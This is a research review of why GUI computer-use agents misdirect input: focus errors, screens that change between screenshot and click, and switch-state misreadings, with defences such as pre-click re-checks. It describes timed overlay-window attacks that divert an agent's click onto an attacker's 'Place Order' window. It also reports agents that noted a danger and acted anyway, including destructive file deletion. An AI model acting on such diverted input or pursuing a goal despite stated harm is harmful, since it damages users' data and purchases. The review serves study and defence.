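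Li and colleagues blame "unstable window focus management" and say that the model did not confirm which window was active before using the clipboard. They mention an obstacle to switching but do not explain it, so Word may never have come to the front, or it may have come to the front and then lost focus. They do not say whether the agent looked at the screen between switching and pasting, so it is unclear whether the agent saw that the wrong window was active and pasted anyway, or never saw it.

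If the agent pasted the data over the cells it had copied, the spreadsheet might look unchanged, but if it had selected other cells, it could have overwritten them. Either way, the Word document would still lack the data.

Several other agents typed before the program or field was ready to receive text. The table shows the assumption behind each action and what would have revealed the problem. The first three cases come from Shao and colleagues and the last from Chai and colleagues.

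| Agent and task | What the input assumed | Actual state | Evidence that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surf, entering terminal commands | A terminal was open and had focus | Surf had not yet opened or focused one | A list of open windows and the current focus |
| llama4-computer-use, entering a social media query | The browser was active | The agent had not activated it | The title of the active window |
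| AppAgent, writing in a chat on a phone | The message field was active | The agent had not activated it | A text cursor in the field, or its focus status |
| An Android agent, searching for "Linear Algebra" in the learning app Coursera | The search bar was active | The agent had not selected it | A search bar that stayed empty, or its focus status |

Shao and colleagues do not identify what received the text in their three cases. They say Surf's commands were meant for a window that did not exist. If Surf sent them as ordinary keystrokes, they would have gone to whatever had focus, and might have been harmless or changed another program. In the Coursera case, the text did not reach the search bar, and the agent kept typing and waiting without making progress.

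It is also uncertain why these agents typed too early. One may have mistaken an inactive search bar for an active one. Another may have assumed that opening a page also activated the field. Both would be wrong beliefs about the interface's state, but an agent can also type too early without any belief about whether the field is active.

Chai and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how people recorded training examples for phone agents. These people sometimes clicked a field before typing, and sometimes did not because the app had already selected it. An agent trained on both kinds of example may learn to type as soon as it sees a search bar. Chai and colleagues say only that this is "possibly" the cause, and they did not test it.

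Shao and colleagues attribute Surf's error to steps in the wrong order, because Surf skipped setting up the terminal. Surf may have believed that a terminal was open, which would be a mode error by the definition above, or its plan may have left out opening one, which would be a bad plan. The commands would be the same in either case.

A test could help separate these explanations by giving the agent the missing fact. If the agent is told that no field has focus and then clicks before typing, not knowing this probably contributed to the error. If it types anyway, a habit or a faulty plan is more likely. None of these sources reports such a test for the cases in the table.

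After the agent types, the screen often provides a clue that the input went to the wrong place. *GUI-Reflection* (2025), in its instructions for generating training examples, lists typing before activating the input field among the natural mistakes that leave the screen unchanged. The Coursera agent would have had this clue after its first attempt. It may have waited because it took the unchanged screen for a delay, though Chai and colleagues do not report its reasoning. Windows-Use, another agent in Shao and colleagues' study, also kept typing after its target field had stopped responding.

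An agent that checks only whether the screen changed can detect misdirected input only when it has no visible effect. If the typed letters trigger shortcuts, they may archive a message or open a menu, and the agent could take the resulting change as a sign of success.

### When the state changes after the observation

An agent can also interpret the screen correctly but act after it has changed. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a window appeared over a "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot, so the agent's click landed on the window.

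Taking a screenshot can even cause the change. In Shao and colleagues' study, an agent called computer_use_ootb had to choose an option from a drop-down list. Its screenshot tool closed the list every time it ran, so the agent kept reopening the list and never chose an option.

In both this attack and the UI-TARS-desktop case, a window covered the button and took the click, but the remedies differ. A second screenshot just before the click could have revealed the attacker's window. UI-TARS-desktop's transparent window had been there all along, so a newer screenshot might not have helped, and the agent needed to find out which window would receive the click.

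## What happens when the screen changes while the agent is thinking?

An agent chooses each click from a screenshot, but the click acts on the live screen, which may have changed since. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, involving files. A program checks that it may safely open the file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name. If someone makes the name refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked.

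Programs can avoid the race by keeping hold of the file itself, so that a change of name doesn't matter, or by asking the operating system to check and open the file in a single step. An agent that clicks at coordinates can do neither. The coordinates work like the file name, since they refer to whatever is at that point when the click arrives. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers also don't let an agent freeze a page while it decides what to do.

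If a screen change alters what the agent's input does in a way that matters, the agent makes a mode error, even if it read the screenshot correctly.

### Ordinary causes

Jiang and colleagues found an example on Forbes magazine's home page. The page loads, and the agent decides where to click to continue reading. A moment later an advertisement appears and partly covers that spot. The agent clicks there anyway and ends up on the advertiser's page. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and avoided it.

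Notifications and dialogs can cause the same problem, but the same change may not divert both clicks and keystrokes. A notification in the corner of the screen does not affect a click in the middle, but a dialog that takes the keyboard focus diverts typed text wherever the dialog appears. Someone using the same computer can also divert the agent's text by clicking in another window.

Often the agent's own last action causes the change. Tool layers usually take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot, which gives the program time to respond. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog, the screenshot arrived before the dialog did. The agent requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the dialog. If the agent had typed something meant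 for the document, the text would probably have gone into the dialog. With the faster screenshots, the agent's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

### Three kinds of change on web pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages they built changed on a fixed schedule while the agent was planning. The table shows the three kinds of change they studied.

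| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A carousel replaces advertisement A with advertisement B before the click | Seven agents failed in all five cases, and three failed in none |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 decides to buy it | All ten agents failed in all seven cases |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | All ten agents failed in both cases |

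The three agents that coped with layout changes were Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use. They act on a chosen page element rather than a point on the screen. If the element moves, the click still reaches it, and if the element is gone, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. Another agent, Midscene, also reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed in every case.

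Of the three kinds of change, only layout changes typically misdirect input. When the ticket price rises, the click reaches the intended button but buys a ticket at a price the user had ruled out. This is still a mode error in the broad sense, because the same click now has a different effect. Other cases have less to do with input. In one, the agent fails if the price of Bitcoin changes before it reports the price, which could also happen to a careful person.

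The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to make the agents fail, so these results show which changes the agents cannot handle, but not how often agents encounter them in ordinary use.

### How long the gap lasts

The observation-to-action gap is the time between an agent's capture of the screen and its delivery of the action based on that capture. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu measured this gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The sample is small, and the gap varies with the situation. In later trials on a checkout page, it averaged 4.06 seconds for the same model. In one trial with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus, it lasted 35.2 seconds.

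Measurements of other agents, including newer ones, range from about half a second to 15 seconds, though they do not all cover the same part of the cycle. Aggarwal and colleagues timed whole tasks, and *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) recorded the model's total time per task. Dividing these totals by the number of steps gives the approximate figures in the table. The other figures come from *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026); *PastForward* (2026), which timed a model running on a phone; and *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which used a small, fast model.

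| Model and setting | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, OSWorld | Whole cycle for one batch of actions | About 15 s |
| Model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone | Model's time per step | Median 8.34 s; one step in ten took over 10.45 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B, clicking a notification | Response | 5.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, browser tasks | Model's time per step | About 2.5 s |
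| GPT-5.4, browser tasks | Model's time per step | About 1.4 s |
| Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, answering brief prompts | Whole cycle | Median 0.57 s |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra includes the time spent carrying out the actions and getting a new screenshot, so the gap before its first action is shorter than 15 seconds. But the model often sends several actions at once, and the screenshot is older by the time the later ones run. Sending one action at a time gives the model a new screenshot before each action, but at its highest tested effort, this raised the average task time from 127 to 183 seconds without changing the score.

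A prompt can close before an agent responds to it. Dong and colleagues showed their agent a prompt that asked for one of three keys and then vanished. The agent missed the deadline in all 42 trials when the prompt stayed for 500 milliseconds, and succeeded in 21 of 42 when it stayed for 650. On an ordinary desktop, a key press meant for a prompt that has closed would go to whatever has focus by then.

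### How likely a change is during the gap

A simple calculation shows why the length of the gap matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a relevant change happens once every ten minutes on average. If changes occur at random, independently of one another and of what the agent does, the chance of at least one during a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−g/600)

| Gap | Chance per action | Chance over 100 actions |
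|---|---|---|
| 6.51 s | 1.1% | 66% |
| 0.1 s | 0.02% | 1.7% |

Real screen changes are unlikely to be independent of one another. After a click, several parts of a page may load one after another while the agent is planning its next action. Many changes also don't affect where the input goes. If only one change in ten redirected the input, the 66% in the table would fall to about 10%.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often actions went out of date on 100 OSWorld tasks. With each of the two models they tested, about 17% of steps were "stale", meaning the action suited the screenshot but no longer suited the screen when it arrived. This is much higher than the 1.1% in the example, but the researchers inferred staleness from changes on the screen, and many of these changes seem to have done little harm. Their system, NightWatch, cut the share of stale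 steps from 17.4% to 8.3% with one model, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, well within the variation between runs.

The calculation does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose when the screen changes. Anyone who controls a web page the agent visits, or runs a program on the same desktop, may be able to time a change to happen between the screenshot and the click. The attacker does not have to deceive the model, which reads a genuine screenshot and makes a sound decision. In Xu's trials of the "Place Order" attack described earlier, all 45 of Claude's clicks landed on the attacker's window.

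### Looking again just before the click

Xu's remedy is to take a second screenshot immediately before the click and compare it with the first. The software makes three comparisons and cancels the click if any of them fails:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target. The click fails this test if a standard measure of similarity, on which identical images score 1, is below 0.92.
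2. It compares the rest of the screen, where no more than 0.2% of the pixels may have changed noticeably.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words such as "alert" or "security" in their titles.

The check stopped the agent in all 180 trials where a window appeared during the gap, and it added less than 0.1 seconds per action. No single comparison would have been enough. A notification in the corner left the target area unchanged, so only the comparison of the whole screen detected it. The window list missed one kind of window, but the comparison of the target area detected it.

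The check prevented fewer misdirected clicks than its 180 successes suggest, because it stops the agent after any large enough visible change, even one that would not have diverted the click. In matching trials without the check, only 75 of 180 clicks landed on the new window, and none did when the window was a corner notification or a dialog in the middle of the screen.

This makes false alarms important, but Xu tested for them in only 30 trials without an attacker. The check stopped none of those trials, but zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Even a rate of 1% per action would interrupt about 63% of tasks that take 100 actions. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, similarly argues that false alarms add up over a long task when a model checks every step.

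The check almost always failed when a web page changed in a way that wasn't visible. It stopped one of 45 such trials with Claude, and only because an unrelated browser animation had changed enough pixels to trigger the check.

Su and colleagues tested their own version of Xu's check, which compared the area around the target before each click. On OSWorld, it reduced stale steps from about 17% to 12–13% without lowering success. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the other, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Most of the losses were on live dashboards and brief notifications. The researchers explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

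Comparing the target area also does nothing for typed text, which needs a check of the keyboard focus instead.

### Watching during the gap

Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the web page itself while the agent plans. It records changes to the page's elements and text, and to the sizes of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the defence checks this record and, if there are any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

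The researchers added the monitor to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed in all 14 of their cases. They ran each case ten times, and the agent never acted on an outdated page. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages could change had made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each action.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the final check and the action. To estimate the risk, Jiang and colleagues assume that the planning time is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds. An attacker who changes the page at a fixed moment then hits a remaining window of w seconds with a probability of at most

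w / (b − a)

if w is shorter than b − a. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 2.6%. In practice the attack succeeded less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed moment and 3 of 1,000 with a random one.

The monitor covers only the page, so it would miss a window from another program. It also reacts to harmless changes such as a new advertisement, a problem the researchers acknowledge but did not measure. On a page with a constantly updating share price, the monitor could cancel one click after another. The researchers' test counts a cancelled action as a success even if the agent never finishes the task.

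Su and colleagues' NightWatch is designed to detect which screen changes matter. A small model watches the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still there. Depending on the answers, the software can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel its action. On the web tasks, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger main model and stayed at 34.7% with the smaller one. With action cancelling switched off, the share of actions that arrived after their target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

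Chen and Wang found that taking a new screenshot and asking the model again after the software cancels an action can make things worse. In one of their tasks, Qwen3.8-27B had to click a slowly moving balloon. At 2 pixels per second, its original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials, but restarting the model when the balloon moved took so long that every click missed. At 4 pixels per second, the original click missed too, but software that updated only the click's position hit the balloon every time. Such updates need rules written for each task, and they do not help when the change requires a different action.

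Restarting worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. Many dialogs and late-loading advertisements also change the screen once and then stay still, so taking a new screenshot and deciding again should usually be enough.

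## How often do current agents make these errors?

No published study appears to report how often AI agents make mode errors per opportunity. To measure this, researchers would have to find every input whose effect depended on something the agent could be wrong about, such as keyboard focus, and count how many had an effect the agent did not expect. They would need a record of the computer's state at each click and keystroke, and some evidence of what the agent believed.

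The closest substitute for a direct measurement of these errors is an experiment with on-off switches. Other studies count failed tasks or software defects, which are weaker evidence of how often an agent is wrong about the interface's state.

### Switches already in the right position

Clicking a switch reverses its state, so an agent asked to turn on Wi-Fi that is already on should leave the switch alone. If it wrongly treats the Wi-Fi as off and clicks, it turns the Wi-Fi off, which is a mode error in the broad sense.

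*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on phone screenshots that contained switches, checkboxes and similar controls. Two models labelled the position and function of each switch, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. They paired each screenshot with two instructions, one to turn the function on and one to turn it off. One instruction required a click, and the other required the agent to report that the task was already complete. The test set had 8,184 cases, half of each kind.

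The table shows how often the models clicked when they should have done nothing. The researchers also tried reminding the models to consider the switch's position, and telling six of them what it was.

| Model | No help | Reminder | Told the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.1% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 25.9% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 33.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7% | 21.0% | 7.7% |
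| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2% | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.4% | 16.1% | 26.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3% | 27.8% | 42.7% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1% | 43.6% | 61.7% |

These figures include clicks anywhere on the screen. GPT-5 clicked in 36.1% of the cases but would have hit the switch in only 3.0%. It may have aimed some of these clicks at something else, but its aim was also poor. When it needed to use the switch, it clicked in 91.9% of cases but hit the switch in only 15.3%. OS-Atlas-7B aimed better and would have wrongly flipped the switch in 28.7% of cases. A newer model with good aim would wrongly flip more switches than GPT-5 if it misjudged them as often.

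The labels also contain mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 of them by hand, 91% had the right position. In the other 9%, a click that counts as needless is actually correct. Let n be the true share of needless clicks, and p the true share of clicks when the agent has to click. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the agent's own, the recorded shares N and P are

N = 0.91n + 0.09p

P = 0.09n + 0.91p

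For GPT-5, N is 36.1% and P is 91.9%, which makes n about 30%. The same correction lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 60% to about 56%. The correction would not be reliable for Qwen-2-VL-72B, because it was one of the two labelling models and may have repeated its own mistakes in the test.

### Misreading or habit?

A needless click is a mode error only if the agent was wrong about the switch. The results suggest that many agents clicked needlessly for some other reason. An agent that misreads an "on" switch as "off" will click needlessly if told to turn it on, and wrongly report success if told to turn it off. Each screenshot appeared with both instructions, so if misreading caused the needless clicks, the two errors should be about equally common. But the agents wrongly reported success in only 0.8 to 3.7% of cases.

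One explanation is that the models tend to click whenever an instruction mentions a switch. Another is that a request to turn something on leads them to misread it as off. In a live test on a simulated Android phone, OS-Atlas-7B was asked to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, and then kept switching the Wi-Fi off and on until it failed the task.

Qwen-2-VL-72B made over 60% fewer needless clicks when it was told the switch's position, while a reminder made no difference, so this model probably misjudged many switches. Some of the gain may be artificial, because an agent that relies on a wrong label is scored as correct. OS-Atlas-7B made almost as many needless clicks after being told the position. For this model and three others, a reminder helped more than being told the position, which suggests that they often did not use information they already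 had about the switch. Neither intervention had much effect on AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

Wu and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models to compare the switch's current position with the requested one before acting. Needless clicks fell to between 2.5% and 3.7%. Because 9% of the labels are wrong, an agent that read every switch correctly would click in about 9% of these cases. The trained models clicked less often than that, probably because they had also learned some of the labelling models' mistakes.

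All nine models are more than a year old. Half the switches in the test set need a click and half do not, but in ordinary use people may seldom ask for a setting that is already in place. The experiment therefore measures how agents handle such requests, but not how often they receive them.

### Misread screens in failed tasks

The closest figures for longer tasks come from Choi and colleagues, who had a language model label the failures of an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows their results for 316 desktop tasks in OSWorld. The last column is based on their instructions to the labelling model.

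| Label | Share of tasks | Mode errors it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | Acting as if a failed action had worked |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | Being wrong about the selection, the text cursor or an open dialog |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | Few, since the agent does not know how to reach a function |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | Typing into the wrong place after a click has missed the field |

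The shares add up to about 250% because a task can have several labels. The paper calls hidden operation blindness the dominant failure on OSWorld, although two other labels were more common.

The 73.1% is also hard to interpret because the labelling model labelled only tasks that failed or partly failed, but was instructed to divide by all tasks. The agent completed 18.3% of all tasks. If the labelling model followed its instructions, it found a misread screen in about nine out of ten failures. If it divided by failed tasks instead, it found one in about 60% of all tasks.

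Either way, the figure is much higher than a rate per action would be. Each task could take up to 50 steps, and a single misreading was enough for the label. If misreadings were independent of one another, a rate of 2.6% per step would produce at least one in 73% of tasks with 50 steps:

1 − (1 − 0.026)^50 ≈ 0.73

On AgentNetBench, which compares an agent's proposed actions with recorded ones, the labelling model checked each action separately and found visual state misunderstanding in 45.1% of them. This is closer to a rate per opportunity, but the agent worked from stored screenshots and never sent input. Some misreadings are also harmless. For example, an agent may misread how a table is sorted but still type a name into the right field.

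The mix of failures varied greatly between benchmarks. With GPT-5.4-mini, grounding errors affected 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld but 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks where many targets are small. These figures may not hold for other kinds of work or for more capable models.

### Defects in open-source agents

Shao and colleagues looked for faults in the software around the model. They chose 40 open-source agents (16 for the web, 17 for desktops and seven for phones) and collected about 2,000 problem reports from users and developers. They narrowed these to 208 candidates using keyword filters, a language model and manual review.

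Half of the candidates were closed reports, which the researchers checked against the developers' discussions and fixes. For the open ones, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other 39 applications for each defect and counted every case they could reproduce as another defect. This brought the total to 335, about 70% of which came from this search.

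About 290 of the failures, or 86.6%, involved incorrect behaviour. In 119 of them, no crash, error message or similar event stopped the agent. Users may not notice or report such failures, so the collection may contain too few cases of misdirected input.

The researchers sorted the failures into 11 patterns, three of which are close to mode errors. The paper does not list the number of failures in each pattern, but its other figures allow an estimate.

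| Pattern | Applications | Estimated failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view leaves out part of the state | 7 | 14 | A window the agent ignores covers a button |
| The agent acts before the interface is ready | 13 | 20–27 | It types before activating a field |
| The tool layer reports success too early | 8 | 11 | The next screenshot still shows the old state |

The first estimate starts from the 88 failures in observing the screen. About 35 of these were invented targets or results (an average of 2.69 in each of 13 applications), and 39 were grounding errors (an average of 2.60 in each of 15 applications). In the remaining 14, the agent's view was incomplete. The third estimate is based on an average of 1.38 cases in each of eight applications, or about 11 in total.

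The second count, of actions that came too early, is less certain because the paper gives only a median per application. Of the 82 failures in carrying out actions, 17 concerned the meaning of an action's parameters. The other 65 were either actions that came too early, which occurred in 13 applications, or badly formatted commands, which occurred in 25. Both kinds had a median of two per application, which requires at least 20 early actions and 38 badly formatted commands. Between 20 and 27 actions therefore came too early. Another total in the paper would leave only about five, but that cannot be right if 13 applications had at least one each.

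Together, the three patterns account for 45 to 52 failures, or about 13 to 16% of the collection. Some of these are not mode errors. One application tried to use a virtual machine that did not exist yet, and SeeAct stopped because it could not see a table column. Other patterns also include mode errors, such as an Escape keypress that ended desktop-agent's own run.

This percentage describes a list of defects, not how often an agent's clicks go wrong. An agent might run into one defect every day and another once a year, but each counts as one failure. The list also leaves out the millions of actions that may have worked. The 1,240 test runs can't be used to calculate a rate either, because the researchers based the tasks on reports of things that had gone wrong. They also excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment, which may have removed some timing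 errors.

### What the latest scores show

Current agents complete far more tasks than the agent Choi and colleagues studied. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further improvements in computer use.

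A higher score puts a limit on how often mode errors can ruin a task. If the score is the share of tasks completed, at most 27.4% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks failed because of a mode error, and the true share is probably much lower, since tasks also fail for other reasons. A rough calculation turns this into a rate per cycle. Aggarwal and colleagues' timings for the same model suggest about 15 seconds for each cycle of observing and acting, or 160 cycles in 40 minutes. If errors were equally likely in every cycle, the chance of one that ruined the task would be at most

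1 − 0.726^(1/160) ≈ 0.2%

The timings come from a different benchmark, so this is only an indication of scale.

The limit does not apply to mode errors that don't make the agent fail the task. An agent that pastes data into the wrong window can notice the mistake, undo it and still pass. An agent that renames an unrelated file can pass without noticing the error if the benchmark checks only the document it had to edit. The increase from 65.7% to 72.6% could come from better planning or more accurate clicks, with no change in how well the model keeps track of focus. Some of it could also come from better recovery after mode errors.

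An agent may also do worse on tasks unlike those in the benchmark. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) let people set their own tasks and compare two anonymous agents on identical computers. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Several agents that did well on OSWorld ranked differently in these votes. The researchers also divided 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and the agents ranked differently in the two groups.

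Wang and colleagues also concluded that fixed benchmarks reveal too little about imprecise actions and about agents that lose track of a long task. The people who voted cared most about whether the agent got the task right, but they also preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes, even when completion rates were similar.

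## How far does the account of human mode errors fit an AI agent?

The definition of a mode error fits an AI agent easily because it refers only to an input, a state and a belief about that state. The explanations for people's mode errors are harder to apply to agents because they involve attention, habit and the feel of a pedal under the foot. Each needs separate evidence before it can explain an agent's errors.

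### What carries over

What an agent's input does depends on the state of the computer, just as it does for a person. For example, typing while a file is selected can rename the file.

A poor display can mislead both people and agents. Degani's switches did not show that the cruise control was about to take over, and the screenshot in the WhatsApp case did not show that a transparent window covered the send button. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten well-known rules for designing interfaces for people and judged that five apply to agents unchanged. One is that users should be able to recognise what they need on the screen instead of recalling it. This helps agents because a model can use only a limited amount of its earlier observations and actions.

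Pilots and agents also have to deal with changes they did not make. An autopilot changes mode when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, and a web page may load an advertisement while an agent is planning a click. A pilot can anticipate the autopilot's next mode by learning its rules. An agent may be able to anticipate a dialog that follows its own click, but it usually cannot predict an advertisement.

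### What an agent does not see or feel

In Sarter and Woods's study, some pilots took minutes to notice that an indicator had vanished from a display they were looking at. An agent that works from separate screenshots can miss a signal because the signal never reaches it. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason a status message that is clear to people may not work for agents.

Suppose a message stays on the screen for d seconds and an agent takes a screenshot every g seconds. If the message appears at a random moment and d is less than g, the chance that a screenshot captures it is

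d / g

If a message appears for two seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every 6.5 seconds, the chance that a screenshot captures the message is about 31%. Keeping the message on the screen until the next screenshot would raise that chance. Making it larger or brighter would not, although it would help a person who tends to overlook the message. A warning sound has no effect on an agent that receives only images.

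Chen and Wang distinguish "missed" evidence, which disappears before the agent observes it, from a "stale" decision, which the agent bases on an older observation even though newer evidence is available. Pilots who overlook a display in front of them are more like the stale case, because the information is available to them.

The foot pedal, which people could feel themselves holding down, has no close equivalent either. Anthropic's desktop tool lets Claude hold a key for a set time, or press the mouse button and leave it down, but the tool layer does the holding and the model has only a record of its request. The viewer with the universal remote similarly had only a memory of the last mode button. Held keys may still have one advantage over Caps Lock, because the tool layer releases the key when the set time is over, while Caps Lock stays on until someone turns it off.

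### Does habit play a similar part?

Norman describes a driver who meant to go to the fish store but drove home out of habit, which he calls a capture error. Agents sometimes seem to make similar errors.

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, asked eight blind screen-reader users to use an agent in their everyday work for three weeks. They gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom. At each step, the model received a screenshot, the accessibility tree and a record of recent actions. The agent ran on GPT-5 during the study and completed 52.5% of the commands. The researchers later repeated the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

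When asked to insert a comment in Word, the agent went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's instructions recommend, although the command was visible on the Home tab. The researchers attributed 102 of GPT-5's 597 failed attempts, or 17.1%, to learned procedures like this one. The share was 8.1% for the other four models combined. Those four models worked in freshly opened programs, while GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers, so the difference may not be due to the models.

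In another 61 of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts, or 10.2%, the agent lost track of the context. For example, it had to create a new sheet in Excel and return to the previous one, but after creating the sheet it could no longer tell which one had been active before.

These percentages describe only the tasks participants chose to try. Some participants avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, or gave up on a type of task after repeated failures.

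Neither example is necessarily a mode error. Clicking the Review tab opens it, as the agent expects. Losing track of the previous sheet could lead to a mode error if the agent then typed into the wrong sheet, but Kodandaram and colleagues do not report that this happened.

The resemblance to a capture error also does not show that the cause is the same. Norman's driver had planned to go to the fish store, but habit displaced the plan. The published example does not show that the agent planned to use the Home tab. It may have overlooked the command there, or treated Microsoft's instructions as the best guide. In a different task, a model looked on the Home tab for a password setting that was under Review. The researchers classified this as a grounding error, although it too could have come from a wrong assumption about where Word keeps a command.

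Experiments with images show that a model's prior knowledge sometimes outweighs what it sees. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pictures in which something had an unusual number of parts. The models' accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on these, while people still answered almost perfectly. Most of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number. Directing the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture moved their answers towards the correct count, so they had the evidence but gave it too little weight.

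In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), by contrast, models asked for the colour of "this" object answered correctly more than 80% of the time, even when the colour was unusual. When asked what colour most such objects are, they often gave the unusual colour in the picture, so the picture outweighed their prior knowledge.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) comes closer to ordinary computer use. After a change in zoom, models clicked whatever was now at the target's old position, which suggests that they had memorised the position. A model that has done this is likely to repeat its mistake whenever the layout changes in the same way, whereas a driver who forgets the fish store through inattention may remember it the next day.

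In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), language models made much the same kinds of errors as people, but order affected the models less strongly and less consistently.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of people and agents using computers. People and agents were more alike in general methods, such as searching or editing, than in individual actions. But the agents made fewer corrections, sought help less often and recovered from fewer problems than the people did. The recordings alone cannot show whether an agent failed to notice a mistake or noticed it and continued.

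A stronger test of habit would vary how often a procedure appears in a model's training while keeping the screen the same. If the model wrongly used a procedure more often when that procedure had appeared more in its training, that would support habit as an explanation.

### When the agent sees the problem and carries on

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. The paper's benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks, split equally among harmless instructions that the context makes harmful, ambiguous instructions, and contradictory or impossible ones.

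The researchers tested nine models and used one of them, o4-mini, to judge the results. On average, the agents showed the tendency in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. On a sample of 48 runs, 93.75% of o4-mini's ratings matched those of human reviewers.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of the disk that serves as extra memory. It wrote that this was unsafe and unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, then tried to enter 20000 in the size field because the user had asked for it. This was not a mode error, because the agent understood what its input would do. A clearer display of the disk's size would not have helped, since the agent had already stated the size.

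Telling the agents to pause and reflect before each step often helped, reducing the rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. This is consistent with the switch experiment described earlier, in which a reminder helped several models more than being told the switch's position did. In both cases, some agents may have had the information they needed but not used it.

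BLIND-ACT does not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, and all nine models tested are now more than a year old. Most of the tasks also test an agent's judgment about whether to do something, not whether it knows where its input will go. In some, the agent lacks information because it did not look. In one task, a folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

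The study also raises a problem with inferring an agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. One agent wrote that a file permission setting of 777 was insecure and that 700 would be safer, then typed 777. Similarly, an agent that correctly states which window is active may not have used that information when it chose its next action.

### The person who shares the machine

People who work alongside an agent can also have mode confusion. They need to know whether the agent is working, waiting or finished, and whether it may still use the keyboard. For example, a user who thinks the agent has finished may start writing an email. If the agent then clicks in another window, what the user types next may end up there.

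*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes 14 rules for systems in which people and machines work together. One is that a display should always show the system's current mode, what the system does and aims for in that mode, and what will make it switch to another. On a shared desktop, this could mean showing that the agent controls the keyboard, which window it is using and when it will hand control back.

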